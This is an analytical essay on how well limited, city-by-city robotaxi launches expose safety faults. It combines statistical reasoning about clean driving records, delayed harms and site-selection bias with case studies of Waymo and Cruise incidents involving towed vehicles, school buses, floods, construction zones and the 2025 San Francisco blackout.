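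They ask whether a fleet will complete a set amount of further driving without an accident caused by its self-driving system, rather than trying to establish the accident rate. The calculation starts from how confident an assessor is, before any driving, that the system has no dangerous fault. It assumes nothing about how often a fault, if there is one, causes accidents, and instead uses the worst case, a fault rare enough to have caused no accident so far but common enough to cause one in the longer period ahead.

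For example, suppose an assessor is initially 92 per cent confident that there is no fault, leaving an 8 per cent chance that there is one. The fleet completes a period without an accident, and the company now wants to drive five times that distance. The worst fault for this plan is one with a 31 per cent chance of causing an accident in the first period and an 84 per cent chance in the next. The clean record lowers the chance that such a fault exists from 8 to 5.7 per cent. The chance of an accident in the longer period is then about 4.8 per cent (0.057 × 0.84), so the company can be just over 95 per cent confident of avoiding one.

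The clean record contributed rather little to that figure. Most of the confidence was there before the cars drove at all, and the more future driving a company wants to justify, the truer this becomes. These are the requirements for 95 per cent confidence:

| Further driving, as a multiple of past driving | Confidence needed at the start | Time that one safe year covers if the fleet grows steadily |
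|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 82% | 5 months |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 years |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 years |
| 100 | 95% | 9 years |

An assessor who initially gives the system a 50% chance of being faultless can justify only a fifth as much further driving as the fleet has already done.

The 92 per cent case would allow a fleet of constant size five more years after one safe year. A growing fleet would use up that allowance sooner. If new cars join at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, so the fleet reaches six times its first-year total after 2.45 years (the square root of 6), only 1.45 years after the safe year ends.

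A sudden expansion shortens the period much more. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years, which justifies ten more years with the same five. It then starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the period falls to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months. Slower growth gives the company more time to notice a fault before the vehicles have driven more than the evidence justifies.

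These results depend on strong assumptions. High confidence that a system has no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple machine on a closed site, such as a truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence that the accident rate is very low, which works only for a short early period. In their example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the rate is below one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants to be 90 per cent confident that the trial will have no accidents. One safe month with one car then justifies a month with three cars. Once the fleet has grown to nine cars and driven 13 car-months safely, that record justifies running the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

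The assessor's initial confidence may also be badly wrong. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same researchers, includes the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima among its examples of this problem.

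Under the method, confidence falls to zero after a single accident. That is reasonable for a small trial of a system that should almost never crash, but a large robotaxi fleet will have some accidents even if it is much safer than human drivers.

The most important assumption in a geographically limited launch is that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and putting more cars on the same streets breaks it. Bishop and colleagues recognise that the growing number of driverless cars will alter traffic, but expect it may become more benign. This may be right for collisions, if driverless cars can predict each other better than they predict people. It is probably wrong for density-dependent harms, where each extra car makes future miles riskier than those already recorded. A year without incidents with 100 cars in one city is therefore better evidence that 100 cars would be safe in each of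 five similar cities than that 500 would be safe in the original city, although the total amount of driving would be the same.

Cars that are safe in one city may be less safe in another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how far safe driving in city A supports a claim about city B. In one case, the cars have driven 69 million miles in A without a death, and the assessor is 80 per cent confident that they are safer in B than in A. The assessor still needs another 69 million miles without a death in B to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars there are 100 times safer than human drivers. More driving in A can't remove the 20 per cent doubt about whether the cars are less safe in B.

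The same mathematics applies when the software changes and the city stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that applies evidence from an old version to a new one, if there are grounds to believe the change was an improvement. A long record can still give little assurance about a particular condition. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that by mid-November 2026, after hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide because of repeated incidents in construction zones.

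### Harms that outlast the test

However many users a test has, it will miss a harm that appears only after they have used the product for longer than the test lasts. Suppose a harm strikes one user in 10,000, always between six months and a year after they start. A three-month launch with a million users would show no cases. A launch with 30,000 users who all start on the first day and continue for a year would have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one.

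People could plausibly become dependent on a chatbot, or lose a skill they no longer practise, this slowly. Prices could also rise this slowly, since margins at the German petrol stations did not measurably increase until about a year after both competitors had adopted pricing software.

Even when a harm can appear from the first day, a short test catches only a small share of the cases. If the delay averages a year and follows an exponential distribution, 22 per cent of the cases among people who joined at the start will appear within three months. If people join at a steady rate over the three months, the figure is about 12 per cent, and a company that treats those cases as the total will underestimate the harm roughly eightfold.

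The season of a launch matters as well as its length. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating summer operation as a sample of winter operation, so a six-month launch that begins in April is a poor test of how a car behaves on ice.

Data can also arrive too late to affect the expansion. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, published a study of Waymo's crashes between 2021 and 2024. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo drove twice that distance in the first half of 2026. In Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), the study's lead author, Eric Teoh, says current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

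A company can get some warning of a slow harm without holding back its product for years. If it launches in the test area a year before everywhere else and keeps monitoring its first users after it expands, a harm that takes two years to develop will appear among them a year earlier than elsewhere. Many companies lose this advantage by expanding after only a few days, or by no longer monitoring the test area once the product is available everywhere.

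### Why early sites mislead

A very large test can still mislead if its location differs systematically from the places that get the product later. Economists call this site-selection bias. It is hard to measure because researchers need many trials of the same product in different places. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found such trials in an American energy-saving programme.

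The company Opower mailed households letters that compared their electricity use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. Electricity utilities paid for the letters, and almost all ran the programme as a randomised trial with a control group that received no letters. By February 2013, 58 utilities had begun 111 trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

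In the first ten trials, which involved 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent. Allcott used two standard methods to predict the savings at later sites, adjusting for differences between households at the early and later sites, such as the size of the home. The methods predicted average savings of 1.92 and 1.67 per cent, but the actual average was 1.26 per cent, so the predictions were between a third and a half too high. In a national programme, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

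The higher prediction was further off mainly because of an adjustment for electric heating. At the early sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and these homes were three times as common at the later sites. Adjusting for this raised the prediction, but the later sites saved less. When Allcott predicted each of the 101 sites separately, the predictions were not positively correlated with the results.

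The early sites were unusual in several ways. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to sign up first, and people there responded more strongly to the letters. Many utilities began with the customers who used the most electricity and so had the most to save. When a utility later extended the programme to another group, the saving was on average 0.09 percentage points smaller than in the previous group. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and then got weaker results, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to the letters.

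Opower and the utilities knew that heavy users would save more, but at first they had little idea which utilities would get the best results. Site-selection bias can therefore arise without anyone deliberately picking flattering sites. Allcott also couldn't remove the bias by measuring the sites better. The utility characteristics Allcott could observe, such as size, ownership and local incomes, explained just under a third of the decline from early to later sites.

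The early sites exaggerated the benefit of Opower's letters, but Allcott also describes a medical case in which selection hid a danger. In the 1990s, two large trials tested surgery for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons whose patients had rarely died. The surgery proved relatively effective in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have been better off with drugs.

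A robotaxi company that begins in a city with wide roads and dry weather may underestimate the harm elsewhere, while one that begins in an unusually difficult city may overestimate it. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

Allcott's preferred remedy is to choose test sites at random from all the places where the programme might eventually run. In the 111 Opower trials, the average for randomly chosen sites came steadily closer to the overall average as more were added. When sites were added in the order they had actually joined, the average stayed too high until nearly all were included. Statistical adjustment for differences between utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and most companies use fewer than that for a limited launch.

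A company that chooses test areas at random still needs a fair number of them if only some can reveal the harm. If a fault appears only in cities with trams, and one city in five has them, the company has to pick 14 cities at random for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with trams. A company that already suspects trams can choose a city that has them, so random selection is more useful for triggers that nobody has thought of.

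## What have robotaxi launches caught city by city?

City-by-city launches should be better at catching the failures of single cars than most other robotaxi harms. Whether a robotaxi misjudges a towed truck, for example, hardly depends on how many other robotaxis are nearby, so a few dozen cars in one city can reveal the problem if they drive far enough. The cars' cameras also record crashes, and American operators must report them to the federal government.

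City-by-city robotaxi launches have exposed many software faults. But in every case below, the company was already running the faulty software in other cities, and several of the first fixes failed.

### How a company enters a city

Waymo starts with people at the wheel. *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (AFP, 2026) reports that the company planned to begin there by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers. Waymo also uses closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Once it trusts the cars in a city, it removes the safety drivers, lets employees ride, and then invites the public. Each step exposes more people to a failure, so the sequence somewhat limits the harm from failures that appear early.

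In Dallas, Waymo began admitting riders from its waiting list in February 2026, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened to everyone about six months later, on 4 August. The opening did not include freeways. Waymo said that day that it would soon begin driverless tests on the city's freeways, the last step before offering rides there.

Widening a service area can be much quicker. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). One of them, San Diego, had opened to the public only eight weeks earlier. A company that widens five areas in the same week can't use the first as a test for the others.

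Sources differ on how many cities share Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles. Paoletto gave 15 in November, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, possibly because some counts split an area into several cities. Most of the cars are in the older markets, with at least 2,600 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

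### Waymo's crash rate and human drivers'

The newest comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own, from June 2026. It covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March in five areas, including Atlanta for the first time. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted every crash, whoever was at fault.

Waymo announced the results as percentages, and *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) also gives the number of crashes avoided. The approximate counts below are calculated from these figures. The intervals are rough estimates based on those counts and treat crashes as independent and the human rate as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

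| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The 94 per cent figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on about three crashes, but even the lower end of its interval is a large reduction.

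Waymo's researchers have written much of this literature. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews two of their papers, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes but 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes, so the advantage was smaller when minor crashes were included. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Waymo.

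A study of insurance liability claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer equipment accounts for little of the difference. Quartz (2026) noted that the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated with Waymo on part of the research, which has passed peer review. The IIHS study, whose authors don't work for Waymo, also found fewer crashes.

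One objection is that the cars drive in easier conditions. Analysts complained to Quartz that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo responds by comparing them with human drivers in the same places, using a benchmark that covers surface streets and excludes freeways. This accounts for much of the difference in roads, but it accounts less well for weather, because Waymo can take its cars off the road in a storm while many human drivers keep driving.

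Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, objects in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that injury statistics leave out blocked fire trucks, cars that drive past school buses and cars that can't cope with flooded roads, all of which can happen without injuring anyone. Koopman also criticises companies that leave out crashes they didn't mainly cause, but Waymo's June comparison includes them. A reader of the article fairly replies that human drivers also do many disruptive things that never reach the injury statistics, so robotaxi disruptions need a human benchmark too.

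Waymo publishes separate results only for cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, which is the bigger limitation for a new city. Most of its cities have no crash-rate record of their own when the company decides whether to expand the service.

Even a small launch can give a useful warning. Suppose that 50 cars in a new city drive 1.25 million miles in six months. At Waymo's average rate across five areas, we would expect about 0.9 injury crashes. If something about the city made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, we would expect about 4.9. A company that stopped to investigate after three injury crashes would catch the problem 87 per cent of the time, with a 6 per cent chance of a false alarm. The rule would be much less likely to catch a modest increase in danger, and it couldn't catch a fault that hadn't yet injured anyone.

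### The towed pickup in Phoenix

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. The software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path, because a towed vehicle normally follows the line of the truck in front.

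Both cars ran the same software, so a situation that caused an error in one was likely to cause the same error in the other. A human driver's misjudgement would have been weak evidence that the next driver would make the same mistake.

Waymo was also running the software in San Francisco and, on a small scale, in Los Angeles. It updated the fleet between 20 December and 12 January, then recalled the software in February 2024. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can usually fix without bringing the cars in. The recall covered 444 vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods*.

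This case comes close to meeting all four conditions for a safety test. The harm occurred, the cars recorded it, and Waymo corrected the software while its fleet was about a ninth of its present size. The recognition condition was only partly met, because Waymo recognized the problem too late to stop the second car. Waymo's later recalls, over school buses, floods and construction zones, did not involve towed vehicles. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because trucks towed at such an angle are rare and a fleet could go a long time without encountering another.

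Timing helped Waymo, whose safety data covered only 7.1 million driverless miles at the end of 2023, according to The Verge. Koopman expects a new set of rare situations to become regular problems each time a fleet grows tenfold, and lists towed vehicles among those that appear at around 100 cars. A larger fleet encounters more of these situations because it drives more miles, whether its cars are in one city or spread over many.

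### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after one.

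Cruise also had driverless services in Phoenix and Austin. Its recall covered 950 cars, and the company estimated that without a correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles by then. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such crash would be 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower. If Cruise had required a million miles without such a crash in one city before opening the next, it would have had at least a 90 per cent chance of passing with the fault still in the software.

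The crash therefore revealed the problem at a fairly lucky time, since it could easily have happened after Cruise had many more cars. Cruise handled the discovery badly. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, and the firm's January 2024 report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's vehicle regulator the day after the crash. At the meeting, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive the regulator, but they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials.

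For the same review, the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the pull-over to the misclassified impact. The cars had thus measured the harm, and staff had recognised it within hours. The last condition, that the finding changes what the company does elsewhere, failed because Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city only on 26 October, after California had suspended its permits. It is unknown whether the software correction would have worked in driverless service, because Cruise never resumed that service before General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

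### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to load or unload children. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall notice that Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the fault to the combination of an existing feature and a software update. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. An update released on 20 August changed how the software predicted what others on the road intended to do. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move the car off to clear the road.

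Waymo had deployed the update broadly by mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, when a video showed a Waymo car passing a bus that was unloading children, according to School Transportation News. At the time, Waymo served Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. All five cities received the update before anyone knew of a case, so none had acted as a test market for it.

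Waymo's internal measurement worked reasonably well. Engineers noticed in October that cars were passing buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, by NHTSA's estimate, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles, which is frequent enough for the fault to show up quickly in a fleet of 3,067 cars.

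Austin's school district had a higher count, with 19 cases documented by late November, according to an NHTSA official's email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district could document them because at least some of its buses have cameras on their stop arms. The known cases are concentrated in Austin and Atlanta, but that could partly reflect where someone was filming, since the same fault might have gone unrecorded in cities without bus cameras.

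Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined and said, when it announced the recall, that it believed its software corrections were sufficient.

The problem continued on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, then asked remote assistance whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The federal accident investigators at the NTSB describe the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had first stopped, as it was meant to after the correction, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. A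 company that tests only its software could miss this kind of failure.

Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses, which is a reasonable comparison. Still, a company can correct all its cars at once, so a repeated error is harder to excuse in a fleet than among individual drivers.

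In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a camera count.

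The third condition, recognizing the problem before wider release, was therefore not met at the start. The fourth was only partly met. Waymo acted on the finding within weeks, but its first fix did not end the incidents.

### Flooded roads

Waymo opened in San Antonio in February 2026 with a 60-square-mile service area, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, and nobody was hurt.

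Waymo's San Antonio launch exposed an existing fault in its driverless software. The company was operating in 11 other cities when Texas Public Radio reported the recall in May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, mostly in older markets. Those miles no doubt included plenty of rain, but they had not led the company to correct how its cars treat deep water on a fast road. The San Antonio launch led to that correction within about two months, with a fleet of only dozens of cars.

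The same day, Waymo restricted driving across its whole fleet at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It did this through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. A failure in one place led to protection in the others within hours, which is what a test market is supposed to achieve. But the restrictions were a stopgap, and according to the recall notice, the final remedy was still in development.

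A month later, on 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta and an empty Waymo car got stuck. The National Weather Service had not yet issued a flood warning, watch or advisory, The Next Web reported, so the part of Waymo's system that relied on official alerts received no alert. A local reporter riding in another Waymo said it repeatedly tried to drive through flooded streets, according to the Miami Herald. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been offline since late April.

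The stopgap was aimed at faster roads, so it may not have covered the Atlanta street. If so, the problem was more that the fix was too narrow than that it failed. Waymo had based it on the road where the first car failed, and the next storm flooded a different kind of road.

In November, a storm also disrupted Waymo's service in San Francisco, where the company had years of experience. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, and Waymo then paused the service at about 11 a.m. Reducing the fleet limited how many cars could get stuck but did not make the remaining cars better at avoiding water.

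San Antonio did not meet one of the four conditions, that a problem be recognized before wider release, because Waymo's other cities already had the software. The fourth condition was only partly met. Waymo changed how it operated everywhere, but it then opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, before the San Francisco flood showed that its cars could still get stuck.

### Does a good record carry over?

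The general crash record seems to carry over fairly well from one city to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in both Phoenix and San Francisco, which have very different streets, though the size of the advantage varied a lot. A company launching in another American city has decent grounds to expect its cars to have fewer ordinary collisions than human drivers.

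The school-bus and flood cases are different because each fault needed a particular trigger, so more miles on dry roads would not have helped in either case. Good behaviour around school buses in Phoenix before August 2025 was evidence about software that Waymo then replaced. The software had handled floods the same way for years, but driving in the older cities had not tested this as driving in San Antonio did.

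Waymo had a clear warning about freeway construction zones in one city before the problem appeared in another. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

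The Phoenix measures had addressed planned closures and missed signs, but the Bay Area cars mishandled a line of cones. Waymo paused freeway rides again, updated the software on 3,871 cars in June and resumed the rides on 25 June. By November, three more cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo issued another recall that month over closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

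In these cases, Waymo quickly applied its fixes in other cities, but the fixes were often too specific. Engineers corrected the version of the problem they had seen, and then a slightly different version occurred in another city. A company could guard against this by varying the trigger in tests before it resumes service, for example by testing cones, signs and barriers separately after a car has responded wrongly to any one of them. It could also count relevant encounters instead of miles. The number of flooded streets its cars have encountered, and the share at which they stopped in time, would better indicate how they will perform in the next storm than another hundred million miles of ordinary driving.

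## What did robotaxi launches miss until fleets grew?

A single robotaxi can fail at a flooded road or a school bus, but some failures happen only when there are many robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars encountered dark traffic lights that evening. Many followed a cautious rule that had worked in smaller outages, but so many cars following it at once helped to jam the streets.

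### The evening of the blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction until someone answers.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

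Anyone judging the fleet at 4 p.m. would have passed it. Waymo didn't explain why the trouble took five hours to start. One guess is that darkness made the cars' detections less certain, since the sun set just before five that day.

During those eleven hours, the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about 1.9 per car. Some official pages give the number of stops as the number of cars. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count, though some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

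The total is a rough measure of the disruption. It includes cars caught in ordinary jams, and Waymo can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help it got. But it also counts a fifty-minute stop the same as a two-minute one. Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, they would add up to 53 hours. The true figure must be higher, but Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors, its elected legislators, how long its cars had blocked traffic.

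As a test of individual cars, the day went fairly well. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Even if every long stop had happened at one of those lights, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

According to the same post, Waymo introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", found that it worked in smaller outages, and began changing it after the blackout to suit the fleet's current size. Each smaller outage had given the company another reason to keep the rule, but none had produced a load close to December's.

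### Fire crews, ambulances and buses

The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Fire department records contain three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
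- At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher who had called Waymo for help was still on hold.

The substation case came more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so overloaded staff probably didn't cause it. Even in a small fleet, a single badly placed car can obstruct a fire crew. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, lists similar cases on ordinary days, including a Waymo car that blocked ambulances responding to an active shooter in Austin in March 2026. A launch with a few dozen cars can reveal this problem if someone records it.

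On a day when San Francisco received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than average, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

Waymo had an earlier warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was activated, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Any changes the company made after June were not enough, since the mayor had to contact it directly again in December.

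SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless car. In seven of the 42 incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number of incidents was much higher because its staff were too busy to write reports, but it says it can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

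Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. After rides end, cars still have to drive back to the depot through dark junctions, and they may send more confirmation requests on the way.

Neither Waymo nor the city had complete records. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four. The city's 42 reports amount to less than 3 per cent of the stops in Waymo's logs. Many of those stops probably bothered nobody, but a company that relied on complaints would have badly underestimated how many there were.

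Complaints are an even weaker guide when a fleet is small. The fire department took 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. and documented trouble with Waymo cars in three of them. If a fleet an eighth of the size had the same share of its cars stopped, we would expect about 0.4 such cases, with about a 31 per cent chance of at least one. A pilot could therefore have an equally bad evening for its size without appearing in the fire department's records.

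At a hearing in March 2026, the city's emergency management chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo's representatives agreed that the companies relied too much on first responders, according to SFCTA.

### How the backlog grows

Waymo also declined to tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty people who take 30 seconds over each request can handle 2,400 an hour. In a blackout, each moving car sends six confirmation requests an hour. A fleet of 100 cars sends 600 requests an hour, which leaves the staff idle three-quarters of the time. A fleet of 800 sends 4,800, so the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour.

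The queue doesn't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. It levels off when 400 cars are still moving and the other 400 are stopped, since the moving cars then send exactly as many requests as the staff can handle. About 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour.

With the same twenty staff, fleets of different sizes settle at roughly these levels:

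| Cars in the blackout | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 20 minutes |

Doubling a fleet from 100 to 200 cars would not change how long its cars wait. Beyond about 400 cars, each extra car adds one to the number stopped in the road and carries no extra passengers. A company with 800 cars could take half of them off the streets at the start of the blackout and still complete about as many trips.

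The example has more long waits than the real evening did. In the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended its service, the imaginary staff would have answered about 2,200 requests, nearly all of them after a wait of more than two minutes. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes over eleven hours, for various reasons.

The order in which staff answer requests matters, as well as the number of staff. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause much worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If staff first help a car in the middle of such a jam, it still can't move until someone deals with the car in front.

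### Could a small pilot have found the fault?

In the example, the large fleet has one remote worker for every 40 cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 100 would have two and a half workers, who could clear 300 requests an hour while the cars sent 600. Half of the cars would be waiting for about ten minutes at a time, just as in the fleet of 800. The overload depends on the number of staff per car, not the number of cars per square mile. If the company adds cars without adding staff to match, the overload appears only in the larger fleet.

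A small pilot could therefore have exposed the fault if the company had staffed it as thinly as a large fleet and a large outage had occurred, but neither is likely. Companies have good reason to staff an early pilot generously, since they don't yet know how often the cars will need help. They also have good reason to assign more cars to each worker later, since much of the saving from driverless cars comes from doing so. In a local outage, a pilot may also be able to borrow remote staff who normally serve other cities. Large outages are rare enough that a company may need many years of operation, added up across its cities, to see one.

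Without waiting for an outage, a company could send its remote staff many simulated requests at once, as website operators do to test their servers, and measure how the waiting time rises. It could also cut the number of staff on a small live fleet for an hour, with spare workers ready to step in. Neither test costs much or requires 800 cars on the road.

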